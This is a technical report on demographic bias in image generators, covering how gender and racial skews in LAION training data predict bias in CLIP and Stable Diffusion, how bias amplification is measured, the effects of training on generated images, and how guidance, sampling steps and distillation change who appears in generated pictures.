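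| Perceived group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Basketball, assault, population growth | Gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin conditions |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms, military service | Islam, religious discrimination, archaeology |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour issues | Fruit and vegetables, markets, natural medicine |
| White | Men's health, ice hockey, motor racing | Beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

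The study doesn't separate topics linked to a combination of race and gender from topics linked to race or gender alone. Islam ranks first for both Middle Eastern men and Middle Eastern women, so that link depends little on gender. "Poverty and hunger" appears only in the list for Black women, with a score of 0.78. But each list stops at 20 topics, and the last topic for Black men scores 0.82, so poverty could be linked just as strongly to Black men and still not make their list.

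Firearms are a clearer case. They score 1.40 for Middle Eastern men. They are not on the list for Middle Eastern women, where the lowest score is 0.80, so their score for women can be no higher than that. This is a difference between men and women within one group. It would be an interaction if the difference were smaller in other groups, but firearms are on neither list for White people, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

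Some of the topics are also puzzling. "Volcanic eruption" ranks third for Black women for no obvious reason, and "Java (programming language)" ranks high for Southeast Asian people because the autoencoders confused it with the island. More importantly, the topics come from descriptions that InternVL3-8B wrote in 2025, whereas an image generator trained on LAION-400M would learn from the original captions. The descriptions may also reflect InternVL3-8B's own stereotypes.

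### Predicting a model's bias from its data

In their main test, Girrbach and colleagues checked whether the words that appear with women in the data are also the words that a model links with women. They used two lists of social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept the categories that appeared in captions at least 100 times, which left 2,261 from one list and 356 from the other. For each category, they took the pictures that showed only women or only men and used the percentage that showed women as the measure of the data's gender bias.

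They measured CLIP's gender bias by comparing the embedding of each category, c, with the embeddings of pictures of women (F) and men (M):

$$d(c) = \frac{\bar{s}_F - \bar{s}_M}{\sigma}$$

Here s̄_F is the category's average cosine similarity to the pictures of women, s̄_M is its average similarity to the pictures of men, and σ is the standard deviation of the similarities across both sets. A positive value means that CLIP places the category closer to women. To test Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they used prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and kept generating until they had 100 pictures that each showed one person with a clear gender, or had made 500 attempts. They measured the model's bias as the percentage of these pictures that showed women.

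They then drew the straight line that best predicted the model's bias, y, from the data's bias, x. The quality of such a fit is usually given as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (y_c - \hat{y}_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c - \bar{y})^2}$$

where ŷ_c is the line's prediction for category c and ȳ is the model's average bias. R² is 1 if every category lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average. The table gives the results for the longer list of categories.

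| Model | Pictures used to measure its bias | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP | CausalFace, a set of artificial faces | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| CLIP | Phase | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| CLIP | LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Its own output | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Its own output | 0.80 | 0.63 |

A simple count of the men and women in images captioned with a word predicts 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias and about 63% in Stable Diffusion's. Patterns were similar across 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for the shorter word list, which includes more adjectives and other words that often appear in captions of pictures without people.

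These relationships are strong, but predictions for individual cases can still be far off. With an R² of 0.64, the typical error is 60% of what it would be if someone guessed the average for every category (√0.36 = 0.6).

R² also doesn't measure whether a model draws women as often as they appear in its training data, so it can't show whether the model exaggerates imbalances in that data. Suppose women appear in 30%, 50% and 70% of the training pictures for three jobs, and a model draws them 10%, 30% and 50% of the time. R² would be 1, although the share of women is 20 percentage points too low for each job. Something similar happens in Stable Diffusion, which drew mostly men for many categories that had mostly women in the data.

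Of 59 crime words, all but "felony" leaned towards men in both LAION-400M and CLIP. But within this set, and among 42 personality traits, a word's bias in the data was a poor predictor of its bias in CLIP. A correlation tends to be lower when all the words lean the same way, and both sets are small. The high R² was for the broad ranking of social roles and may not hold for narrower subjects.

### Whether the data caused the bias

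We would expect this fit if models learn their gender bias from the pictures and captions, but it doesn't prove that they do. The models could also resemble LAION-400M because both reflect how people in general write about and photograph men and women.

Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, but Girrbach and colleagues compared these models with LAION-400M, assuming the two datasets are similar. They still found an R² of 0.63, although their counts came from a dataset other than the one the developers used. Some of the models' gender bias could also come from their CLIP text encoder, which OpenAI trained on data it has not released.

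Stronger evidence requires changing the data and seeing whether the model's bias changes too. Maluleke and colleagues did this on a small scale by training face generators on different mixes of Black and white faces. Girrbach and colleagues summarise a 2025 comparison by Zahraa Al Sahili, Ioannis Patras and Matthew Purver that comes close to such a test for CLIP. It compared OpenAI's model with a copy of the same size trained on LAION-400M. Both models' datasets contained 400 million pairs. The copy had more gender bias but less racial bias than the original. The difference in data is the most likely reason, although the two teams may also have trained their models slightly differently.

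The same comparison found that moving from LAION-400M to a set of two billion pairs doubled the gender skew. Adding data doesn't dilute a bias if the new pictures contain the same bias or a worse one. When Birhane and colleagues compared captions from the two collections, the hate content rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in the larger set, an increase of about 15%, or 12% on their most cautious estimate. The larger set's rate amounts to some eight million pairs. One possible cause of the increase is that LAION had lowered the minimum CLIP score from 0.3 to 0.28, which let through more pairs whose captions and pictures matched badly.

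Dataset size has a less consistent effect on racial bias, and evidently matters less than what the data contains and which model is trained on it. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports that racist and dehumanising classifications, particularly of Black men, got worse with the larger dataset. A 2024 follow-up by Abeba Birhane and others tested 14 models on photographs of faces. With the larger dataset, some large models became 65% more likely to label Black men "criminal" and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way. Some smaller models became less likely to do so, and the models labelled fewer people as animals.

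Girrbach and colleagues also tried to predict racial bias in models from LAION-400M, but the results were inconclusive because too few captions mentioning a given social category were paired with pictures of people who weren't White. This imbalance makes it harder to study how racial associations pass from the dataset into models. The researchers suggest training models on rebalanced data to investigate this.

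### Associations through other words

In most of these tests, 30% to 40% of the variation in gender bias remains unexplained. Girrbach and colleagues first checked whether a curve would fit better than a straight line, but it raised R² by only one to three percentage points. They consider indirect co-occurrence a more promising explanation.

An image generator can learn a gender bias for a word from captions that don't contain that word. Suppose a dataset has only 100 captions with the word "farrier" (a person who shoes horses), and half of them go with pictures of women. Counting these pictures would show no gender bias. But if most of these captions also mention "blacksmith", and the dataset has 50,000 pictures of blacksmiths, nearly all of them men, a model may learn that the two words mean similar things and draw farriers as men too.

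One way to measure this would be to connect words that often share a caption into a network, then use a method called label propagation to pass each word's gender bias to its neighbours. Girrbach and colleagues leave this for future work, so nobody yet knows how much of the remaining variation it would explain. Some of that variation is probably measurement error. With 100 generated pictures per category, the percentage of women can be off by up to ten points by chance, and the counts for rare words in LAION-400M are also uncertain.

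### The data behind current models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022. Outsiders can't repeat this analysis for today's commercial image generators because the developers keep their training data secret. Birhane and colleagues complained in 2023 that Google's papers on its Imagen and Parti generators left out critical details about the training data.

Secrecy seems to have increased since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that AI companies' average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the questions and the set of companies changed. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Midjourney, an image company, scored zero on all 20 questions about data in Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*.

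The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for this, intended as a "common minimal baseline".

Midjourney completed the form for its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) but revealed little about its training data. It discloses that it used more than a billion images, including crawled, licensed and synthetic ones. In the field for large public datasets, it names none and refers to "a wide variety of data publicly accessible online". It lists the main websites it crawled as ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". Midjourney could have described who appears in the images in a field for other relevant characteristics, but used it for general remarks about variety and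 cleaning.

Other developers are similarly vague. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) describes the data for its Flux models as a "proprietary mix" from sources such as third parties, contractors and users. In its EU summary for FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs (2026) puts the amount of text between one billion and ten trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code section 3111* mentions trillions of tokens of text, image, audio and audiovisual content for its systems as a whole.

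Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers its Firefly Image Model 5, and Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) covers its newest image generators. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) propose a way to judge the quality of such summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. But even an excellent summary would not allow an audit like the one of LAION-400M, because auditors need the pictures and their captions, or at least links to them.

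AIAL's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists models that AIAL believes need a summary but for which it could not find one. They include two versions of FLUX.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. In Balestri's test of neutral prompts, the Gemini model mostly generated images of women, but outsiders cannot check that default against Google's data.

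## Whether image models exaggerate the bias in their data

A model can rank occupations by gender in the same order as its training data and still push most of them further from an even split. Amplification means that a model's pictures are more biased than the comparable part of its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it for gender and occupation with this formula:

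$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures for an occupation, and T is the percentage in the training pictures. If women make up 30% of the training pictures and 20% of the generated ones, the training pictures are 20 points from an even split and the generated ones are 30 points from it, so A is 30 − 20 = 10 points. A negative result means the model reduced the skew.

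The formula treats male and female majorities alike, so a rise from 70% women to 80% also counts as 10 points. It fails when the majority switches from one gender to the other. A rise from 40% women to 60%, for example, counts as zero. Seshadri and colleagues therefore left such occupations out of the average. One was "supervisor", which had among the largest shifts in the study, from 65% women in the training pictures to between 5% and 18% in the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

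The result also depends on using an even split as the reference. A drop from 45% women to 40% is 5 points of amplification by this formula, but if the reference were 30% women, the same drop would reduce the bias by 5 points.

### Why labour statistics can't show amplification

Many audits say that a model amplifies bias when its pictures are more skewed than the workforce. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, object that this comparison can't separate a model that exaggerates its data from one that faithfully copies skewed data. If W is women's share of the workforce, the gap between the output and the workforce has two parts:

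$$G - W = (G - T) + (T - W)$$

Only G − T measures the change between the training data and the output. It can differ greatly from a comparison with the workforce, as it does for pilots. About 9% of American pilots are women, according to the figure Gupta and Brown used. For "a portrait photo of a pilot", Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew 12% women, slightly more than the workforce figure. But women made up 30% of the people in a sample of training pictures whose captions mentioned pilots, so their share fell by 18 points between the data and the output, which the comparison with the workforce doesn't show.

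### Matching the captions to the prompts

Seshadri and colleagues tested 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each occupation, they used four prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" and "a photo of an engineer at work", and generated 500 pictures per prompt. For the training data, they searched LAION's captions for the occupation and randomly selected 500 of the matching pictures. In both sets, they kept only pictures with a single face whose gender CLIP labelled with at least 90% confidence. Seven people labelled 200 of the pictures, and their majority label agreed with CLIP's 98% of the time.

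Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the gender skew by 12.57 points on average, but the training captions were very different from the prompts. About 60% of the captions gave the person's gender through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a name, which the prompts never did. Some captions also used the occupation word in another sense. "President" could mean the head of a company or a cricket board, whereas the model tended to draw heads of state, often American ones.

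Seshadri and colleagues then repeated the comparison with training pictures whose captions were more like the prompts. In one version, they dropped every caption that stated a gender. In a second, they used text embeddings to find the 500 captions closest in wording and meaning to each prompt. In a third, they combined the two methods. The table gives the amplification in percentage points.

| Captions of the training pictures | SD 1.4, all prompts | SD 1.5, all prompts | SD 1.4, "photo of the face" | SD 1.4, "portrait photo" |
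|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| No stated gender | 8.66 | 7.97 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Similar, with no stated gender | 4.35 | 3.59 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears, and the amount left depends on the prompt. For "photo of the face", it is too small to distinguish from zero, but for "portrait photo" it is almost 9 points. The word "portrait" may have male associations of its own, though the study didn't test this.

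Seshadri and colleagues also used the training captions as prompts, generating ten pictures per caption, and the average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This is partly because the model drew the stated gender 98% of the time when a caption gave one. For captions without a stated gender, the amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but statistically different from zero.

They regard this test as a lower bound, since few users write prompts that match a training caption. The model may also have partly memorised some of the pictures paired with these captions, which would make its output look more faithful than it would be for new prompts.

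### Captions mention the unexpected gender

Much of the gap arises because people writing captions are more likely to mention a person's gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated a gender, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. Across occupations, captions were less likely to say that someone was a woman in jobs where the pictures showed more women (a correlation of −0.46).

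The table applies the rates for mechanics to an invented set of 1,000 pictures, 25% of which show women.

| Mechanics | Gender in caption | No gender in caption | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 170 | 80 | 250 |
| Men | 225 | 525 | 750 |
| Share of women | 43% | 13% | 25% |

The prompt "a mechanic" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, so a model that matched the pictures with those captions would draw about 13% women. Someone who compared this with the 25% in the whole set would report 12 points of amplification, even though the model had not exaggerated the bias. Seshadri and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole dataset disappears or reverses within its parts.

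For mechanics, the captions explain only some of the results. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the sampled training pictures, and the same captioning rates would leave about 9% women among those whose captions don't state a gender. Women were under 2% of the mechanics Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for three of the prompts, but 35% for "a photo of a mechanic at work". Prompt wording evidently matters a great deal for a single occupation, even if captions account for much of the average across occupations.

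Later work has sometimes cited the study as straightforward evidence of amplification. Smith and colleagues, for example, cite its figures that women are 25% of the engineers in the training data but about 10% of those the model generates. These figures come from an opening illustration, in which women are also 10% of the training-data engineers whose captions, like the prompt, don't state a gender. The illustration therefore shows no amplification when only those captions are counted. In the detailed results, women are 20.6% of the engineers in the training images and between 0% and 10.6% of those in the generated images, depending on the prompt and model version.

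Felix Friedrich and others used the same kind of data but did find amplification in Stable Diffusion, and Zhang and colleagues cite their study in describing the evidence as inconclusive. Friedrich's team chose training pictures by how well they matched the prompt, regardless of their captions. A caption search can miss relevant pictures, such as one of a mechanic at work with a caption that names only the car. The amount of amplification found therefore depends on which training pictures count as comparable, and there is no agreed rule for choosing them. Neither method can isolate the effect of CLIP's text encoder.

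### What this means for users

Someone who asks for pictures of a mechanic and gets ten men sees the same skew whether the model exaggerated the bias in its data or copied it. Any effect on viewers comes from the pictures and doesn't depend on what was in the training data. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) cites a preregistered survey experiment in which seeing a narrow range of AI-generated faces increased participants' racial and gender biases, while seeing a more inclusive range could reduce them.

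The distinction matters more to developers because it affects where they look for the cause. If captions cause much of the skew, adding pictures labelled "female mechanic" may do little to change what people see when they type "mechanic". Seshadri and colleagues advise people who assemble datasets to consider how users write prompts, and suggest that rewriting captions to resemble those prompts might reduce amplification.

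Auditors who count the women among all the mechanics in a dataset can overestimate the share of women a plain prompt will produce. Testing only one prompt can lead them to overestimate or underestimate the share of women a model draws. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew 9% women for "a portrait photo of an attorney" and 65% for "a photo of an attorney at work".

### Age, race and combined attributes

Seshadri and colleagues studied only the association between occupations and binary gender. The experiments with face generators measured representational imbalance, and they avoid the problem of captions because they used no prompts. In those experiments, the shares of men and women in the well-trained models' output differed very little from the shares in the training data.

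The evidence on age is less settled. Perera and Patel reported that a diffusion model trained on the FFHQ faces generated fewer people over 50 than its data contained, and *Gaussian Harmony* reported the same for people over 40 with a model trained on FairFace. Their agreement suggests a real effect, but software has trouble labelling borderline ages consistently. Zhang and colleagues also found that the share of "young" faces was still fluctuating late in training, after the shares for many other attributes had stabilised. Two developers who stopped training at different points could therefore get different results from the same data.

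Roos and colleagues ran a useful but artificial test of whether models amplify bias in combinations of attributes. They trained a diffusion model on faces chosen so that nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men, which made young men and old women rare. A model that amplified this pattern would draw even fewer of them, but an auditor who asked for equal numbers of young and old people could still find about as many men as women overall. The same trained model made the rare combinations either rarer or more common than in the data, depending on the settings used to generate the pictures, so amplification is not a fixed property of a trained model.

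Captions might affect combined groups more than single ones. Suppose that captions mention gender for 68% of pictures of Black female mechanics and, independently, race for half of them. Only 16% of these pictures would then have captions that mention neither, compared with 32% if captions never mentioned race. A model given a plain prompt for a mechanic would have very few pictures of Black women to draw on. This is a conjecture, since Seshadri and colleagues didn't label race.

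### Training on generated pictures

People post generated pictures online, where developers may collect them to train the next model. Even a small amplification could then build up. Suppose that each model draws d points more men than its training data contains, and that each new training set combines a fraction r of the original pictures with pictures from the previous model. Over many rounds, the men's share of the output approaches

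$$p + \frac{d}{r}$$

where p is their share of the original pictures. If d is 2 points and half of every training set is original, the output ends up 4 points above the original share. If only a tenth is original, it ends up 20 points above. With no original pictures, the share keeps rising until the model draws almost no women. The calculation assumes that d stays constant, which real models needn't obey.

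In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested a single round of training on generated pictures. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the pictures in a dataset of 2.8 million with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained versions of CLIP on the resulting datasets. As the share of generated pictures grew, the gender gap in how well the model found the right picture for a caption shrank. The gap between age groups grew, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. About half of the results showed no clear trend. In a separate test with a smaller dataset, one of two captioning models became more biased by skin tone.

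Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results. The original data was already very skewed, so replacing images with biased generated ones may not have changed it much. One labelled sample had about ten times as many people with lighter skin as with darker skin. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces, which could have hidden people's gender or age from the new model. Better generators would blur fewer faces, which would remove this accidental benefit.

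The design may also underestimate the problem. Chen and colleagues generated each replacement picture from the caption of the picture it replaced, and Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification under that condition. People who post generated pictures often write shorter prompts, which leave more for the model to fill in. The experiment also trained models that recognise or describe pictures, so it doesn't show what would happen to an image generator.

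In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) had Stable Diffusion generate pictures for 1,000 captions, trained it further on those pictures, and repeated this for ten rounds. When they tested it on ten occupations, its pictures generally showed more women than before, even for occupations where they had already shown mostly women.

Jobs with mostly men did not become more male, as they would have if the model had simply exaggerated existing majorities. Hu and colleagues noticed that the colours became more saturated with each round and suspected that the model associated strong colours with women. When they reduced the saturation after every round, the gender split for most occupations moved back towards its starting point. This is good evidence that a technical side effect can change who appears in the pictures without any change in the captions.

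In a medical experiment, the drift went the other way, towards men. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a generator of chest X-rays on real scans, 53% of them from men. They trained each later generation only on the previous generation's pictures. By the fourth generation, about 70% of the X-rays appeared to be from men. The odds of an X-ray appearing to be from a man had doubled, an average increase of about 19% per generation. The apparent ages had also narrowed towards middle age.

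Adding real scans helped, but inconsistently. When half of each training set was real, men made up 52.6% of the fourth generation, close to the original share. But He and colleagues found that the effect on gender varied between mixtures, so this doesn't establish that half is enough. The spread of ages was slightly worse with 25% real scans than with none, and best with 75%. Using up to five times as many generated scans didn't help with gender. The final share of men was 74.2%, the same as in a comparison run with a constant number of scans.

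Developers may not notice such drift if they monitor only the quality of the output. Zhang and colleagues found that the versions of their face generators with the best image-quality scores didn't always stay closest to the data's shares. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models trained repeatedly on their own text, where demographic disparities grew before the usual signs of deterioration appeared. Image models can also lose variety by copying. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), diffusion models trained on their own pictures gradually stopped producing new images and began to reproduce the ones in their training set.

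Converting images to text and back can change the demographics of the people shown, even without retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had a model describe photographs, then gave the descriptions to Stable Diffusion 3.5 as prompts. After one such exchange, the people in the generated pictures tended to look younger than those in the original photographs, and in pictures about emotions, more of them looked female.

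The instructions called only for the person's activity or emotion, and most descriptions used neutral words such as "person". A photograph of an angry woman could therefore become a prompt about an angry person, so the gender in the generated image depended on Stable Diffusion. Human captions often mention a person's gender when it is unexpected, but these descriptions usually left it out.

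## How guidance, sampling and later training change the bias

The same trained network can produce more or less biased pictures, depending on the settings used to run it and on any later training. Guidance, the setting with the best-understood effect, makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but less varied.

### What guidance does to a group's share

For the usual method, classifier-free guidance, developers hide the caption from the network for some of the training pictures. The network therefore learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation, the program calculates both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

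$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here y is the encoded prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and w is the guidance strength, where 0 means no guidance. Many programs display 1 + w instead, so the default of 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 corresponds to w = 6.5.

In an idealised version, guidance raises the probability of each picture given the prompt to the power 1 + w, then divides it by the picture's overall probability to the power w. If pictures differed in nothing but the group of the person shown, the same would hold for each group's share:

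$$p_w(g \mid y) \propto \frac{p(g \mid y)^{1+w}}{p(g)^{w}}$$

The table applies this formula to three of the invented datasets, for the prompt "a doctor". The figures are illustrative, and no study has measured them.

| Dataset | Group | Share of all pictures | Share of doctors, no guidance | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 800 men and 200 women, no association | Women | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
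| Equal numbers, mostly male doctors | Women | 50% | 20% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Associations that cancel out | Women in group B | 25% | 10% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Associations that cancel out | All women | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the second dataset with w = 1, the formula gives 0.2² / 0.5 = 0.08 for women and 0.8² / 0.5 = 1.28 for men, so women's share is 0.08 / 1.36, or 6%. In the first dataset, women make up the same share of doctors as of people in general, so guidance doesn't change that share. Without guidance, a faithful model trained on either dataset would draw 20% women. An auditor who can change the guidance could therefore use a single prompt to tell an imbalance from an association, at least in this idealised case.

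The third dataset shows how guidance could worsen an intersectional bias without anyone noticing. Women in group B and men in group A almost disappear from the pictures of doctors, but half the doctors are still women and half still belong to group A.

Real pictures differ in many other ways, which can change the result. Suppose that in the dataset of 800 men and 200 women, the 80 male doctors all wear white coats that no other man wears, while the 20 female doctors dress exactly like 20 women who aren't doctors. A man in a white coat is certainly a doctor, but a woman in those clothes is a doctor only half the time. Guidance favours pictures that clearly fit the prompt. With w = 1, each picture of a female doctor gets half the weight of a picture of a male one, so women's share of the doctors falls from 20% to 11% (10 of 90), even though men and women in the dataset are equally likely to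 be doctors.

In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved that idealised guidance leaves every group's share unchanged if, among the pictures for a prompt, the score for how well a picture fits has the same distribution in every group. It isn't enough for the groups to have the same average score.

### Where real guidance departs from the formula

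In practice, guidance doesn't quite produce the idealised distribution, because the formula describes finished pictures but the program applies guidance to noisy ones. Raising probabilities to a power and then adding noise gives a different result from adding the noise first, a mismatch that *What does guidance do?* (2024) discusses. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that neither DDPM nor DDIM, two common ways of running a diffusion model, generates the idealised distribution. For a related design that fills in masked symbols, *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the output departs from that distribution at every guidance strength above zero, although guidance with w = 1 had little effect of any kind.

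Guidance could reduce the share of minorities even where the formula implies no change. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analyses prompts whose pictures form several clusters, some more common than others. While a picture is still mostly noise, guidance pulls it harder towards the average of all the clusters, which lies closest to the common ones. As a result, fewer pictures can join a rare cluster when the clusters separate. In the last steps, guidance makes the pictures within each cluster more alike.

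If female doctors formed a small cluster, this early pull could reduce their share of the generated pictures, even with the dataset of 800 men and 200 women. Jin and colleagues confirmed that strong early guidance reduces variety in real generators, but they didn't test demographic groups. They also model pictures made without a prompt as a single cluster, so their analysis can't represent a dataset in which women are rare overall.

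The loss of variety seems to have a limit. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved a similar simplified case exactly in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. They found that guidance concentrates pictures around the one the model would draw if its starting noise were zero, but only up to a point. They then tested FLUX Klein, a recent open model, on prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. Stronger guidance produced more of the version they had predicted, but the other version never disappeared. An even gender split might shift in the same way, although their examples don't involve gender or race.

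### Measured changes in gender and race

Kim and colleagues measured how much guidance changes who appears. If Q_s is women's share at guidance setting s, Q_r is their share at a reference setting and T is the target, the total bias has two parts:

$$Q_s - T = (Q_s - Q_r) + (Q_r - T)$$

One part of the bias comes from changing the guidance and doesn't depend on the target. The other part is the bias the model already has at the reference setting.

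Kim and colleagues generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance settings. In FLUX.2, women's share of the faces varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points per occupation between settings of 1 (no guidance) and 5. At each occupation's most skewed setting, one gender made up an average of about 94% of the faces, 44 points from an even split. In Stable Diffusion 3, the racial makeup of the faces also shifted with guidance, by about 20 points.

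The idealised formula predicts far larger changes. For the dataset with mostly male doctors, it predicts only one woman among about 33,000 doctors at the usual guidance setting of 7.5. It therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

Guidance also exaggerated male majorities more than female ones. The table covers 25 occupations, with four prompts for each, grouped by the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. The last two rows include only the cases in which the majority grew.

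| Effect of guidance | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases where a male majority grew | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Cases where a female majority grew | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average growth of male majorities, in points | 8.4 | 18.2 |
| Average growth of female majorities, in points | 5.2 | 13.1 |

The cause seems to be what the models draw without a prompt. Guidance left the share of women unchanged in occupations where it was about 61% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2. If the models drew men and women equally often without a prompt, that share should be 50%, so the higher figures suggest that they draw mostly women. Guidance pushes pictures away from that default, and so towards men. By the idealised formula, guidance with w = 1 would reduce an occupation's share of women in FLUX.2 from 55% to 47%.

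Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by shifting the empty prompt's embedding towards "male". The share that stayed the same was then 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% in FLUX.2, and the difference between male and female exaggeration shrank in both models. This is good evidence that the empty prompt causes part of the asymmetry. It may also help explain why *A Large Scale Analysis* found that Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 models exaggerated male majorities in more occupations than female ones. Having too many women in pictures made without a prompt can lead to too many men in pictures made with one, so anyone looking only at the finished pictures could easily misjudge what the model had learned.

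Correcting a model at one guidance setting doesn't keep it balanced at others. Kim and colleagues took two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been gender-balanced at a guidance setting of 7.5. When they changed the setting, women's share still varied by an average of 13.2 points in one version and 19.3 in the other. They left combinations of attributes for future work, so the predicted loss of groups such as the women in group B remains untested in these models.

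### The number of steps and added noise

Roos and colleagues varied several settings while keeping the trained model fixed. Besides the faces of mostly young women and old men, they used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where each digit usually had its own background colour. Digits have no social meaning, but a program can measure the bias in these images almost perfectly.

Stronger guidance generally increased the bias. The digits matched their usual colours less often than in the training data when guidance was weak, and more often when it was strong. The faces showed the same pattern, but its size is uncertain because Roos and colleagues give the share of faces that fit it as 95% in one place and 99.5% in another.

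With ten colours, very strong guidance exaggerated the link between a digit and its colour for the digits 0 to 5, but weakened it for 6 to 8 and eliminated it for 9. The usual colour for 9 was grey, which is close to the average of all the colours, and guidance pushes pictures away from the average. The no-prompt default in Kim and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect. Guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish a prompt's pictures from pictures in general, and these may not be the most common features of that prompt's pictures.

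The number of steps used to remove the noise also affects the bias. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" using between 6 and 250 steps, and kept roughly 700 to 7,000 usable pictures at each setting. As the number of steps increased, men's share rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, and it kept rising after scores for picture quality had levelled off. In one test with digits, changing only the number of steps moved the share with the usual colour from 46% to 74%.

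Roos and colleagues suspect that taking few steps causes small calculation errors early on, which send some pictures towards rarer outcomes. Later steps tidy up the picture without undoing the change. Some programs also add fresh random noise during generation. In the digit experiments, adding more of it increased the bias, possibly because most paths from noise to picture lead to the common outcome, so a random jump is likely to land on one of them. The noise had this effect only if the program added it while the colour was being decided, not at the very beginning or end.

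In a version with two background colours per digit, both associations grew stronger with more steps and more noise. But Roos and colleagues measured the colours separately, so the result doesn't show what happened to rare combinations.

A study that runs a model at one setting can therefore find amplification, while another study of the same model at a different setting finds a reduction. Roos and colleagues suggest that a very large number of sampling steps comes closest to showing what a model has learned. But an auditor who wants to know what users see should test the settings that users have.

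### Faster versions of a model

Generating a picture in dozens of steps is slow, so developers often train a faster model to imitate the original in a few steps, which is called distillation. On the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, SDXL, a widely used version of Stable Diffusion, has an implicit score of 89.3, where higher means less bias. Three distilled versions of SDXL score between 85.8 and 87.8. They also do worse than SDXL when a prompt names a group.

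The drop in the implicit score isn't necessarily minor, because the cosine formula behind it compresses differences between very skewed models. If the score covered only gender, with equal shares as the reference, 89.3 would mean about 11% women and 85.8 about 1%. The real scores average sex, race and age, so they can't be converted this way.

The type of bias changed less. Luo and colleagues' manifestation factor, which is meant to distinguish a general default from associations, was almost the same in two of the distilled versions as in SDXL. In the third, SDXL Lightning, it was 65.7, compared with 62.5 in SDXL.

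This need not conflict with the finding that fewer steps reduce bias, because a distilled model has learned to take large steps, whereas running an ordinary model for fewer steps introduces errors. The distilled model may also have learned from pictures made with guidance, which would build in the effects of guidance. The benchmark can't test this explanation because it compares only finished models.

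### Training on human preferences

Many developers train a generator further on people's preferences. They show people several pictures, ask which is best, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The generator then learns to make pictures that the reward model scores highly. This adds a source of bias that researchers can't detect by counting the original training pictures.

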